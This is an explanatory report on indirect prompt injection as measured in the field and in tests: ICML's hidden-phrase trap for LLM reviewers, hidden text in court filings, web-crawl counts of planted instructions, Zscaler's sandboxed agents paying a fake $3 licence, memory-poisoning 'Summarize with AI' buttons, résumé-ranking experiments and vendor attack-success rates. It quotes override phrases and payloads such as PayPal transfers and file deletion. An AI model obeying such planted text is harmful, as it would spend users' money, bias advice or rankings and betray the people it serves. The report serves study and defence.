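4. A person checked every match, partly to clear reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were merely reporting it.

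ICML found 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people. Fifty-one of them had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted all 795 reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person their authors had designated to review other papers in return had broken the rule.

ICML must have received roughly 25,000 submissions, since 497 papers were about 2% of the total. Nihar Shah, who led the check, says it covered all of them. The conference therefore planted hidden instructions in more than a thousand times as many papers as Lin found with them.

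### Field evidence of compliance

The ICML check is rare evidence that AI systems in everyday use follow instructions in hidden text. Unlike the flan email or the résumé count, it produced a record of both the planted text and the resulting reviews, for thousands of papers. The reviewers chose their own AI tools and used them for real work, in conversations that researchers had not set up.

Chance can't explain the matches. A list of 170,000 phrases gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, and only one pair counted as a match for each paper. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000. The reviewers are also unlikely to have included the phrases as a joke, because they had promised not to use an LLM and many had their own papers at stake.

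There is good evidence that a system read the planted text and followed it in these 795 reviews. The reviewers then submitted the results, apparently without noticing the two odd phrases. This is technically indirect prompt injection, but few people would call it an attack, since the conference was enforcing a rule that the reviewers had accepted. An author could use the same method for less innocent purposes.

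ICML's figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers put a paper into an LLM. Some models would have ignored the instruction, and some reviewers would have deleted the phrases or rewritten the text in their own words. Anyone who had heard of the check could avoid it, and it was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. In the organisers' tests before the submission deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. If the real rate was 80% and nobody edited out the phrases, the 795 matches would mean that reviewers pasted in about 1,000 AI-written reviews. The true number is probably higher, since some reviewers must have edited them out.

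A model was also unlikely to refuse this request, because it could include the phrase and still write an honest review. A request to praise a bad paper conflicts with that, and *Publish to Perish* found a model that ignored the order to leave out criticism. ICML's result shows that hidden text can change what a model writes, but not that it can change the model's judgement of a paper.

### The check at NeurIPS

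NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar check later in 2026. Its rules ban reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) says the phrases included "The claims of the paper". A human reviewer might well write that, so a match would be weak evidence unless several phrases appeared together. The organisers declined to give details, saying this would make the check less effective.

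The hidden text also misled honest reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He found instructions in one paper, assumed the authors had put them there, and initially rejected it. He changed his mind after finding the same kind of text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without learning of their mistake. The organisers say they have told anyone who contacted them not to penalise the authors.

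Future investigators could repeat Auer's mistake. Hidden text in a paper used to be good evidence against its authors, but now the conference may have added it. To tell, an investigator would need the version that the authors originally submitted.

Reviewers disagree about the method. Auer says a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Shah reports "overwhelming support" at ICML from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI reviews without doing any work.

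### A court filing in Connecticut

Hidden instructions have also appeared in a court filing. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court that contained tiny white text. It told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and to work towards reversing a clerk's earlier decision against him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media confirmed the text was there by downloading the documents from the court's website.

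Court staff noticed that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than usual. Judge Walter Spader ordered him to explain himself, and Elliott responded by hiding more text. The added text was mostly nonsense, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), and included a greeting expressing hope that the reader couldn't see it and a link to a Nosferatu video.

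Elliott said he had been auditing the court to find out whether it used AI, and that the later messages were a joke. Spader didn't believe him. The audit explanation has the same weakness as the researchers' claim to be catching lazy reviewers. A neutral instruction could have revealed an AI system, but Elliott asked for a result in his favour.

The text had no effect on the case, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes Judge Spader's decision of 6 August: "The wrong lies in the attempt". Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now file everything on paper. Alston & Bird says this is apparently the first time a US court has punished a litigant for trying to manipulate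 a court's AI tools.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, said that it had noticed and ignored them and that they gave it reason to doubt his good faith. A litigant therefore can't rely on hidden text staying hidden, since a chatbot may disclose it to a judge. But this was one test of one model, and a chatbot's explanation of its own decision is weak evidence of how it reached that decision.

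Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a Brazilian labour-court case from May 2026 in which two lawyers hid an instruction telling the court's AI not to challenge the documents attached to their filing. The court's system, Galileu, flagged the passage before the model processed it. The court fined the lawyers about $16,000, a tenth of the amount in dispute, and reported them to the bar.

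## Planted instructions counted on the public web

People who write résumés or court filings know roughly who will read them, but someone who puts instructions for AI systems on a web page can't tell which systems will visit. Researchers who search for such pages usually can't tell either. Some researchers also gave what they found to models in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to learn what an assistant might do with it.

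The security company Kaspersky published one of the earlier searches in 2024 on its research site, Securelist. Its researchers searched ordinary search engines and Kaspersky's own collections of email and scam pages for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", and selected just under 1,000 pages containing the wording. The injections among them came from job seekers praising themselves, companies praising their products, people protesting against AI, and social media users taunting suspected bots. They found no spam email or scam page that used the technique maliciously. By 2026 other companies had found some, and one team had counted planted instructions across a large part of the web.

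### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took about half of its October 2025 edition, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search had three stages:

1. The team gathered attack phrases from earlier research and swapped in synonyms, which produced a list of 3,963.
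2. Software looked for every phrase in each page's code and in its HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. It found 27,860 matches.
3. The team grouped matches with the same wording and placement, and two reviewers judged whether the text instructed an AI system or merely discussed such instructions. They accepted every match in a header, where these phrases have no ordinary use.

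The team confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Explicit commands to an AI system were almost 90 times as common in the hireEZ résumés, but the résumé detector could catch more because it looked for hidden text in any wording.

Adding results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instances. The team searched these services only for the phrases, so it had no overall total from which to calculate a rate for the extra cases. The estimate of eight per million is therefore based on Common Crawl alone.

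A few people can greatly affect these counts. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts. In the full collection, one host has 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a particular website. A request to repeat a fixed piece of text forever appears on 1,018 hosts. Almost exactly as many hosts use a header named X-LLM, so the requests probably come from copies of one server configuration. Across all instances, 54 wordings account for 95%.

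In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the instances, and people who had placed listings on a site, such as job adverts or goods for sale, wrote another 18%. Only 220 instances, or 1.8%, were in visitors' comments and forum posts. Few people seem to be trying the comment attack that worked on the Comet browser, at least on the sites that Common Crawl copies.

### What the text asked for

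The reviewers sorted all 15,387 instances by aim. An instance could have more than one, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's work | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Don't train on this page |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Drop the earlier instructions and do something else |
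| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authority on its subject |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive probably isn't meant that way. A site owner who plants a request for random numbers in his own pages is most likely trying to spoil them for companies that collect text to train models. It's hard to call one such notice in the sample an attack on anyone who stays away from the site. The notice combines the request with a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property.

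The 13 attempts at data theft came from 10 hosts. Nine targeted the developer's instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys. Even these attempts include jokes, such as a page with an instruction for the AI system to email out a copy of its prompt with a limerick about cheese.

Another 48 instances, on 40 pages, promoted job candidates. One was an instruction for the screening software to give a candidate 10 out of 10 in every category and take five points off everybody else. The number is small partly because most applicants send their résumés straight to employers, so web crawlers can't access them.

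### Traps for automated job applicants

People who advertise jobs also plant instructions. Kaspersky's researchers found a client on a freelancing site who told any AI assistant answering the advert to reply as a pirate. Another client complained that scammers and spammers were using bots, and told the bots to answer only "I am a bot". The client can then discard any reply from a bot that followed the instruction.

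Khodayari and colleagues found the same kind of trap in 2025. One advert told AI assistants to begin the application with "I AM A BOT" or to use the phrase "aligns perfectly", and told human readers to ignore the rule. They counted 2,499 such challenges, including some in sign-up forms, forums and support chats. Listings of all kinds, including job adverts, contained 2,124 instances of planted text, so text aimed at applicants' software may well outnumber the 48 attempts to sway employers' software.

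"Aligns perfectly" is a poor phrase to plant because people write it in cover letters without a chatbot's help. An employer who rejects every letter containing it will lose honest applicants, the same problem that NeurIPS had with its less distinctive phrases. "I AM A BOT" avoids that problem, but an applicant who reads the draft will delete it. The trap also can't distinguish a bot that sends hundreds of applications from a person who pasted one advert into a chatbot for help with the wording.

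Other sites use honeypots, which ask an AI system to do something that reveals it is an AI. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 of these. One asks visitors to request a particular page and supply their model name and the sum of two numbers. An ordinary crawler might follow the link but wouldn't do the arithmetic, so a correct answer in the site's server log would be good evidence that a language model read the instruction and obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues worked from copies of pages and had no access to such logs.

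Some planted text is helpful. Google found site owners asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries, and Unit 42's report on planted text opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. Most users would want their assistant to respect that notice. An assistant that ignored every instruction on a web page would ignore the notice along with the scams.

### Sandbox trials with text from real pages

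To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it. They gave 13 models each page in four forms, asked for summaries, and checked all 5,200 by hand.

| Form in which the model received the page | Complied | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
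| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The team's explanation is that a model reading HTML can see that a passage is in a comment or hidden by a style, while in plain text the passage looks like an ordinary paragraph. Some HTML runs failed because the pages are long and some models ran out of room. But excluding the failed runs raises compliance on HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so the failures explain very little of the gap.

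The three smallest models complied in 8% of their 300 plain-text runs, the highest rate in the paper. The other model groups complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text runs. Across all 5,200 runs, models complied 81 times, or 1.6%.

The two closed commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in a quarter of their runs, and the smallest models did so in about one in 20. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

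These rates probably overstate compliance with the kind of planted instruction most common on the web. About half of the 15,387 instances are in HTTP headers, which a tool that extracts a page's text never passes to its model. In the trials, the only page format that included headers had the lowest compliance. People who put a request for random numbers in a header may be doing it more to protest than to protect their sites.

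By a rough calculation, an assistant that read random pages as plain text would encounter planted instructions about eight times per million pages. At 3.9% compliance, it would obey them about once in three million pages. But assistants don't read at random, and a scammer can use search rankings to draw them to a particular page. The trials tested only summaries, so they can't show whether a model that wrote a strange summary would also send an email or make a payment.

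### Google's 32% rise

Google's researchers also scanned Common Crawl and published their results in April 2026. They searched for common phrases, used Gemini to assess the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Using an LLM saves labour, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that an LLM used as a detector may itself be manipulated by the text it is assessing.

Most of the instructions Google found were harmless or commercial, such as pranks that change an assistant's tone and requests to recommend a business over its competitors. Some of the promotional text looked as if an automated marketing tool had written it. One site tried to punish AI visitors by luring them to a page that sends endless text. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the user's files, and Google thought most of these came from individuals experimenting or joking. It did not find significant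 use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no count for either month. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would be 32%, as would a rise from 25,000 to 33,000, but the smaller rise could easily be due to chance or one person with a large website. Monthly editions of the archive also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. If the figure compares raw counts, a larger archive could have produced the whole rise.

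Khodayari and colleagues also looked at change over time by checking older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text. The share was 77% at six months and 93% at three months. These figures show that much of the text stays up for a long time, but not that it became more common. The team started from pages that had the text in October 2025, which excluded pages that had dropped it before then. The share would therefore rise towards that date even if the total on the web had stayed the same.

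News coverage went well beyond Google's findings. AI News (2026) reported that web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. The researchers had described attempts that would manipulate an AI system "if successful", but reported no hijacked agent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, although only eight pages in a million contained them.

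### Pages collected by security companies

Security companies can also search their telemetry, the data their products collect while protecting customers. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes 12 cases found this way. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in April, describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found using four trigger phrases.

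Unit 42 gives percentages but not the total number of detections. Of those detections, 28.6% were attempts to get irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get an AI moderator to approve something. These figures don't show how common such attempts are or whether any worked. Whoever wrote the military-glasses page, the subject of Unit 42's unconfirmed "bypass", had numbered the hiding methods in the code as layers. Using so many methods at once makes sense for someone who can't see which of them work, if any.

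The two largest data sets give different figures for how much planted text is hidden. Unit 42 found 38% of it in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found 87% hidden. Khodayari and colleagues searched headers, which browsers don't display, and this explains some of the difference. They also counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. That includes plenty of pale grey text that people can read.

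Sewani's list includes both real threats and pages that look much more innocent. One page he classifies as theft of access keys also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is a hidden string that players have to find, so the page is probably a puzzle whose author didn't want chatbots solving it. A page classified as brand injection belongs to a blogger who wanted credit for his writing and asked for the word "cows" to appear repeatedly, and another asks for a poem about corn.

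Sewani says that in every case an AI agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". He shows the code of ten pages, but doesn't show that an agent visited them or that any action followed. He also takes repeated wording as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues saw far more repetition, but write that their data does not show coordination. According to Securelist, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" was already a popular joke in 2024. People copying a joke would also produce repeated wording.

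Some requests on these lists could do serious harm if an agent carried them out. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both found a page with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Several pages contain commands to delete files. In 2024, Kaspersky's researchers treated an identical command as a joke because they thought it naive to imagine that anyone would give an LLM both internet access and full control of a computer. Less than two years later, Cline's bot could run shell commands, though only on a temporary machine, a precaution other developers may not take.

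### The $3 licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns that appear financially motivated. Zscaler also tested how models responded to both.

One campaign imitates the documentation for Python software. The scammer filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for the software, or for help with an error, would find it. Hidden text tells the agent that it must buy a $3 developer licence to clear the error, and gives a card payment link. The page also gives the option of paying 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and produces a fake licence key once the money arrives. The scammer repeated the demand in JSON-LD, a format that websites use to describe their content to search engines, perhaps because some agents trust it more than ordinary text. Zscaler traced nine similar sites through the same GitHub account.

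The request works differently from a demand for random numbers because it fits the user's task. A programmer's assistant that hits a licence error might reasonably conclude that it needs a licence. If it believes the page, it can lose the money while still following its instructions.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models, ten times the overall compliance rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, but they counted individual runs, while Zscaler counted models and doesn't say how often it tried each one. Zscaler's agent also had a payment tool and a task that seemed to call for payment.

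The other campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address ending in "auction". Hidden text tells AI systems to rank the site first for DeBank searches and to avoid mentioning the word "auction". Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they would trust for DeBank:

- With the real DeBank site among the pages supplied, no model accepted the fake.
- With other pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
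- With the fake page alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

Without the real DeBank site for comparison, a model can miss a copy, as could a person who has never heard of DeBank. Supplying the real site fixed the problem in this test, which suggests that a search tool could protect users by looking up the official address before judging a site.

Zscaler's tests show what could happen to an agent like the one it built, in a sandbox with no real money at risk, though the company says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The only evidence from outside the sandbox is the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet. The payments there were all larger than the amount requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams.

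The wallet doesn't settle the question. The page also takes cards, and a card payment doesn't appear on a public ledger, so there may be victims whom nobody outside the payment company can see. A payment of exactly 0.0012 ether wouldn't have proved much, because human visitors see the same payment options and a hurried programmer could have paid.

The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* presents the sandbox result as actual thefts. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a public database entry with an AI-written summary, goes further and lists the case as an incident with realised harm. It refers to "financial losses", although Zscaler identifies no one who lost money.

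### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Many websites now offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's chatbot with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future conversations. An assistant with a memory feature may store such an instruction and apply it weeks later, when the user asks for advice on something else.

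Unlike text in a web page, the text behind the button reaches the model as the user's own message. A model trained to trust its user over a web page therefore has no basis for rejecting it, and users do ask assistants to "remember this". However, a user who looks at the chat window can see the message.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

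This is a kind of deception, because the button is presented as a way to get a summary but also does something else. The firms may have thought of it as marketing, and Microsoft compares it to manipulating search results. The potential harm is greater than in the random-number cases because several prompts promoted sources of health and financial advice, where a biased recommendation matters more than it would for a recipe site.

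Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone received a biased answer. Its story of a finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract on bad advice is invented and uses a fictitious company name. Microsoft says the planted instructions' success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. It could probably learn more, since it gives customers a query that finds users who clicked such links.

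The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that more than 50 companies were involved, but that is the number of prompts, which came from 31 companies.

### What the searches could not find

The studies looked in different places, and their results differ accordingly.

| Study | Where it looked | How it searched and checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
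| Securelist, 2024 | Search engines; Kaspersky's email and scam pages | Known phrases, then sorting by purpose | Just under 1,000 pages with the wording; no malicious use in spam or scams |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition; Censys; Shodan | 3,963 phrases, then human review | 15,387 instances, 12,075 of them from Common Crawl |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | Phrases, then Gemini, then human review | Mostly pranks and promotion; no counts |
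| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Automatic detection | 12 cases described; shares without a total |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | Four phrases, then analysis of the code | Ten pages |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites | Analysis of the code, then sandbox tests | Two campaigns |
| Microsoft | Links in 60 days of email | Analysis of prompts inside the links | 50 prompts from 31 companies |

Adding the results together would count some pages twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the $5,000 PayPal page, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both report a site designed to make agents buy running shoes.

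The choice of phrases also biases the results of a phrase search. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instances they found were attempts to replace the model's task, and conclude that developers should start by detecting such attempts. But their list consisted largely of phrases for replacing a task, so the figure is weak evidence about the text they missed. Microsoft's buttons send an assistant a request to summarise a page and remember its publisher. That request doesn't override any instructions, so a search for "ignore previous instructions" would miss it, along with data injection.

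Khodayari and colleagues note that their search could also miss instructions in other languages, disguised wording and text inside images, and that a site can show one page to an ordinary crawler and another to an AI agent. They therefore present their count as a lower bound on explicit text instructions, which is fair here because people reviewed the matches and removed the false ones.

The counts also leave out whole categories of material. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that block crawlers, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. The largest counts would therefore not include the profiles that produced the flan recipe and the "My Lord" message. Google planned a separate study of social media. Public crawls also can't reach private email and shared documents, which AI assistants in offices routinely read, and Microsoft's search of email covered only links.

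Searches like these would have missed both of the confirmed attacks of 2026, because the message to Grok was on X and the title that misled Cline's bot was up for only about five minutes.

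## Controlled tests of how often models obey

To measure how often models obey planted text, researchers plant it themselves, run a model many times and count how often it complies. They need these tests because finding planted text in a search doesn't show which systems obey it, and two confirmed attacks are too few to give a rate. Résumé screening is one of the simpler cases to test because the outcome can be a single number, the candidate's rank.

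### Ten résumés and one added sentence

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rank ten invented résumés against a job advertisement for an IT support specialist. They then added one sentence to one résumé and compared its new rank with its original rank.

The test used two sentences. The first, a minimal form of data injection, described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified but listed no actual qualifications. The second, an instruction injection, instructed the model to classify the candidate as fully qualified and better than all the others, whatever the résumé contained.

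Baxi and colleagues ran each version for 100 rounds, in random order, on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. In some trials, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In others, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained and the share of rounds in which the candidate moved up.

| Who cheated | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
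|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 places; 86% | 0.6 places; 7% |
| One of ten equal candidates | Command | 4.1 places; 85% | 2.4 places; 60% |
| One of the five stronger candidates | Praise | 1.5 places; 59% | 0.1 places; 14% |
| One of the five stronger candidates | Command | 2.0 places; 79% | 1.0 places; 49% |
| One of the five weaker candidates | Praise | 3.0 places; 41% | 0.0 places; 7% |
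| One of the five weaker candidates | Command | 6.5 places; 93% | 2.6 places; 46% |

The average starting place among ten equal candidates is 5.5, so no sentence can raise a candidate by more than 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, a line of empty praise raised candidates by almost that much. The praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the command had a much larger one.

With DeepSeek and the command, a weaker candidate who cheats ranks ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. The five weaker candidates can't start lower than eighth on average, even if they fill places six to ten, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the cheating candidate at about 1.5. Baxi and colleagues write that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one, which is too mild for this case.

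### When most candidates cheat

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once and ran 30 rounds of each arrangement. With ten equal candidates, DeepSeek's rank gains and success rates fell steadily as more of them cheated, and approached zero once about 80% did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for the command.

Arithmetic explains part of this. If eight of the ten cheat and all eight finish above the other two, their average place is 4.5, only one place better than their starting average of 5.5. If all ten cheat, the average gain must be zero. But arithmetic alone wouldn't also bring the success rate close to zero. Baxi and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence found in most of the résumés no longer sets anyone apart.

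Honest applicants could still lose out despite this result. If eight of ten candidates cheated with a sentence that still worked, the two honest ones would come last. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure the effect on candidates who left their résumés alone.

Real applicant pools are probably far from that point. If about one résumé in 100 contains hidden text, as in the hireEZ data, an applicant who uses it will usually compete with few others who do, the condition in which it worked best.

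The sizes of these gains may not carry over to real hiring. The ten candidates had the same experience and the same résumé template, so the model had little else to distinguish them and one extra sentence had a large effect. The prompt also didn't warn the model that a résumé might contain instructions. Zhang and colleagues point out that commands are less reliable in systems that split a résumé into fields before scoring it.

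### A benchmark without a language model

*ResumeShield*, published in September 2026, uses a benchmark of 104 invented documents, 72 of which contain planted commands. All 72 commands worked on an undefended screener, and none worked on a defended one.

The screener in this test is a short program, not a language model. It follows any command it recognises in the operator's instructions but ignores commands inside the markers placed around the résumé. The undefended version omits these markers and the defended version includes them, so the 100% and 0% results both follow from the program's rule. Jay Barach, who wrote the paper, acknowledges that the figures don't predict how a deployed system would behave and that such markers would be only partly effective with a real model.

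The filtering results are more informative because they depend on how the commands were worded and hidden. With three filters running but no fence, 12 of the 72 commands got through, since the filter that looks for known phrases missed reworded commands. Barach's separate detector missed only four documents, and in all four the reworded command was in plain view. To get past both kinds of check, an applicant would have to leave the command where a recruiter could read it.

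### Rates for browsing, email and coding agents

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks and report how often agents obey planted instructions, usually as an "attack success rate". Anthropic's cards are the most useful here because they separate the results by type of task, number of tries and safeguards. VentureBeat noted this breakdown in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

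Some tests replay fixed attacks, so the attacker can't adapt to the model's responses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, collected these attacks in public competitions where people tried to hijack agents. NIST's AI centre worked with it on one of the competitions. Gray Swan then selected attacks that had worked on several models and ran them against newer ones.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives a 2.0% chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts works against the model, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while other companies' models ran as public services, which may have had safeguards of their own.

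Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger version of the test and reports an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 tries. The rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding, and 0.0% when it used software tools directly, the category closest to an assistant handling email.

Other tests let the attacker adapt. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, after practising on the same scenarios against earlier models, and 200 at each of 14 screen-control scenarios. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated environments, with ten tries each.

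Anthropic ran these three tests with and without safeguards. In the coding and screen-control tests, the safeguards were probes, which check what the agent reads for injected instructions. The browsing test used auto mode, which adds a second check that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All results are with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on.

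| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Adaptive, trained on earlier models | 200 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Screen control | Adaptive | 200 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | Professional testers, adaptive | 10 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

OpenAI reports robustness scores instead. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's October figures for that model as 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. These scores alone don't show how many tries the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, or which safeguards were on.

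Gray Swan launched its own public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither report says whether the attacks adapted or which safeguards were on.

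### Why one ranking won't work

Ranking all these percentages together would be misleading. In the two Anthropic cards, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 tries in July and 4.8% in September, on a test with the same name.

Gray Swan had enlarged the test from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun running it with its general blocking filters on. The filters send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the September score may partly reflect that model's responses. July's 2.0% for Opus 5 and December's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon may not be directly comparable, because they may come from different sets of attacks.

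Two tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted Gray Swan's fixed attacks better than Claude Sonnet 5 did (attack success rates of 2.0% and 5.9% within 15 tries), but it resisted browser attacks less well (3.70% and 0.93% of tries succeeded). Claude Mythos 5's 2.6% rate on the fixed attacks was the second-lowest among the models Anthropic compared, but the browser attacks succeeded against it in 29.7% of tries. A recruiter choosing a model for an assistant that browses the web would learn little from the fixed-attack score.

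The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per try or per scenario. In the coding test, 0.56% of tries succeeded against Opus 5, but at least one try succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios (33%). Both figures are correct, so a developer who wants a reassuring number can quote the lower one, and a company selling security products can quote the higher one.

Fixed attacks also put some models at a disadvantage. People who compete to hijack a model tailor their text to it, so that model tends to do badly when Gray Swan replays the text later. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison, which is fairer but means that each card covers a different set of models.

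VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in June 2026 and found that the developers differed in what they tested and published. Anthropic used outside benchmarks and an internal browser test, OpenAI used an internal test of the connectors that link its assistant to other services, and Meta had no system card for a closed model. Comparisons are most reliable between models in the same edition of the same test, with the same number of tries and the same safeguards.

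### From one exposure to a hundred

A low rate can still produce a success if an agent meets planted text often enough. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of obeying each time, and each exposure is independent of the others, like separate throws of a die. The chance that it resists one attempt is 0.99. The chance that it resists 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

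1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

At a rate of 0.1%, it takes 1,000 exposures to reach the same 63%.

The formula predicts more successes than published tests found. The table below uses results from the Opus 5 card, Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and Opus 4.5 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success on one try | Tries | Predicted if independent | Observed |
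|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

An average success rate mixes scenarios that are easy to attack with others that may be impossible, as the last row shows most clearly. Shade made 2,800 attempts to control Opus 5 through the screen, and about 15 worked, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. Repeating an attack helped only where the model had a weakness.

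*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research suggesting that a large collection of successful attacks can turn out to be near copies of a single attack. A hundred versions of one trick give an attacker fewer real chances than a hundred different tricks.

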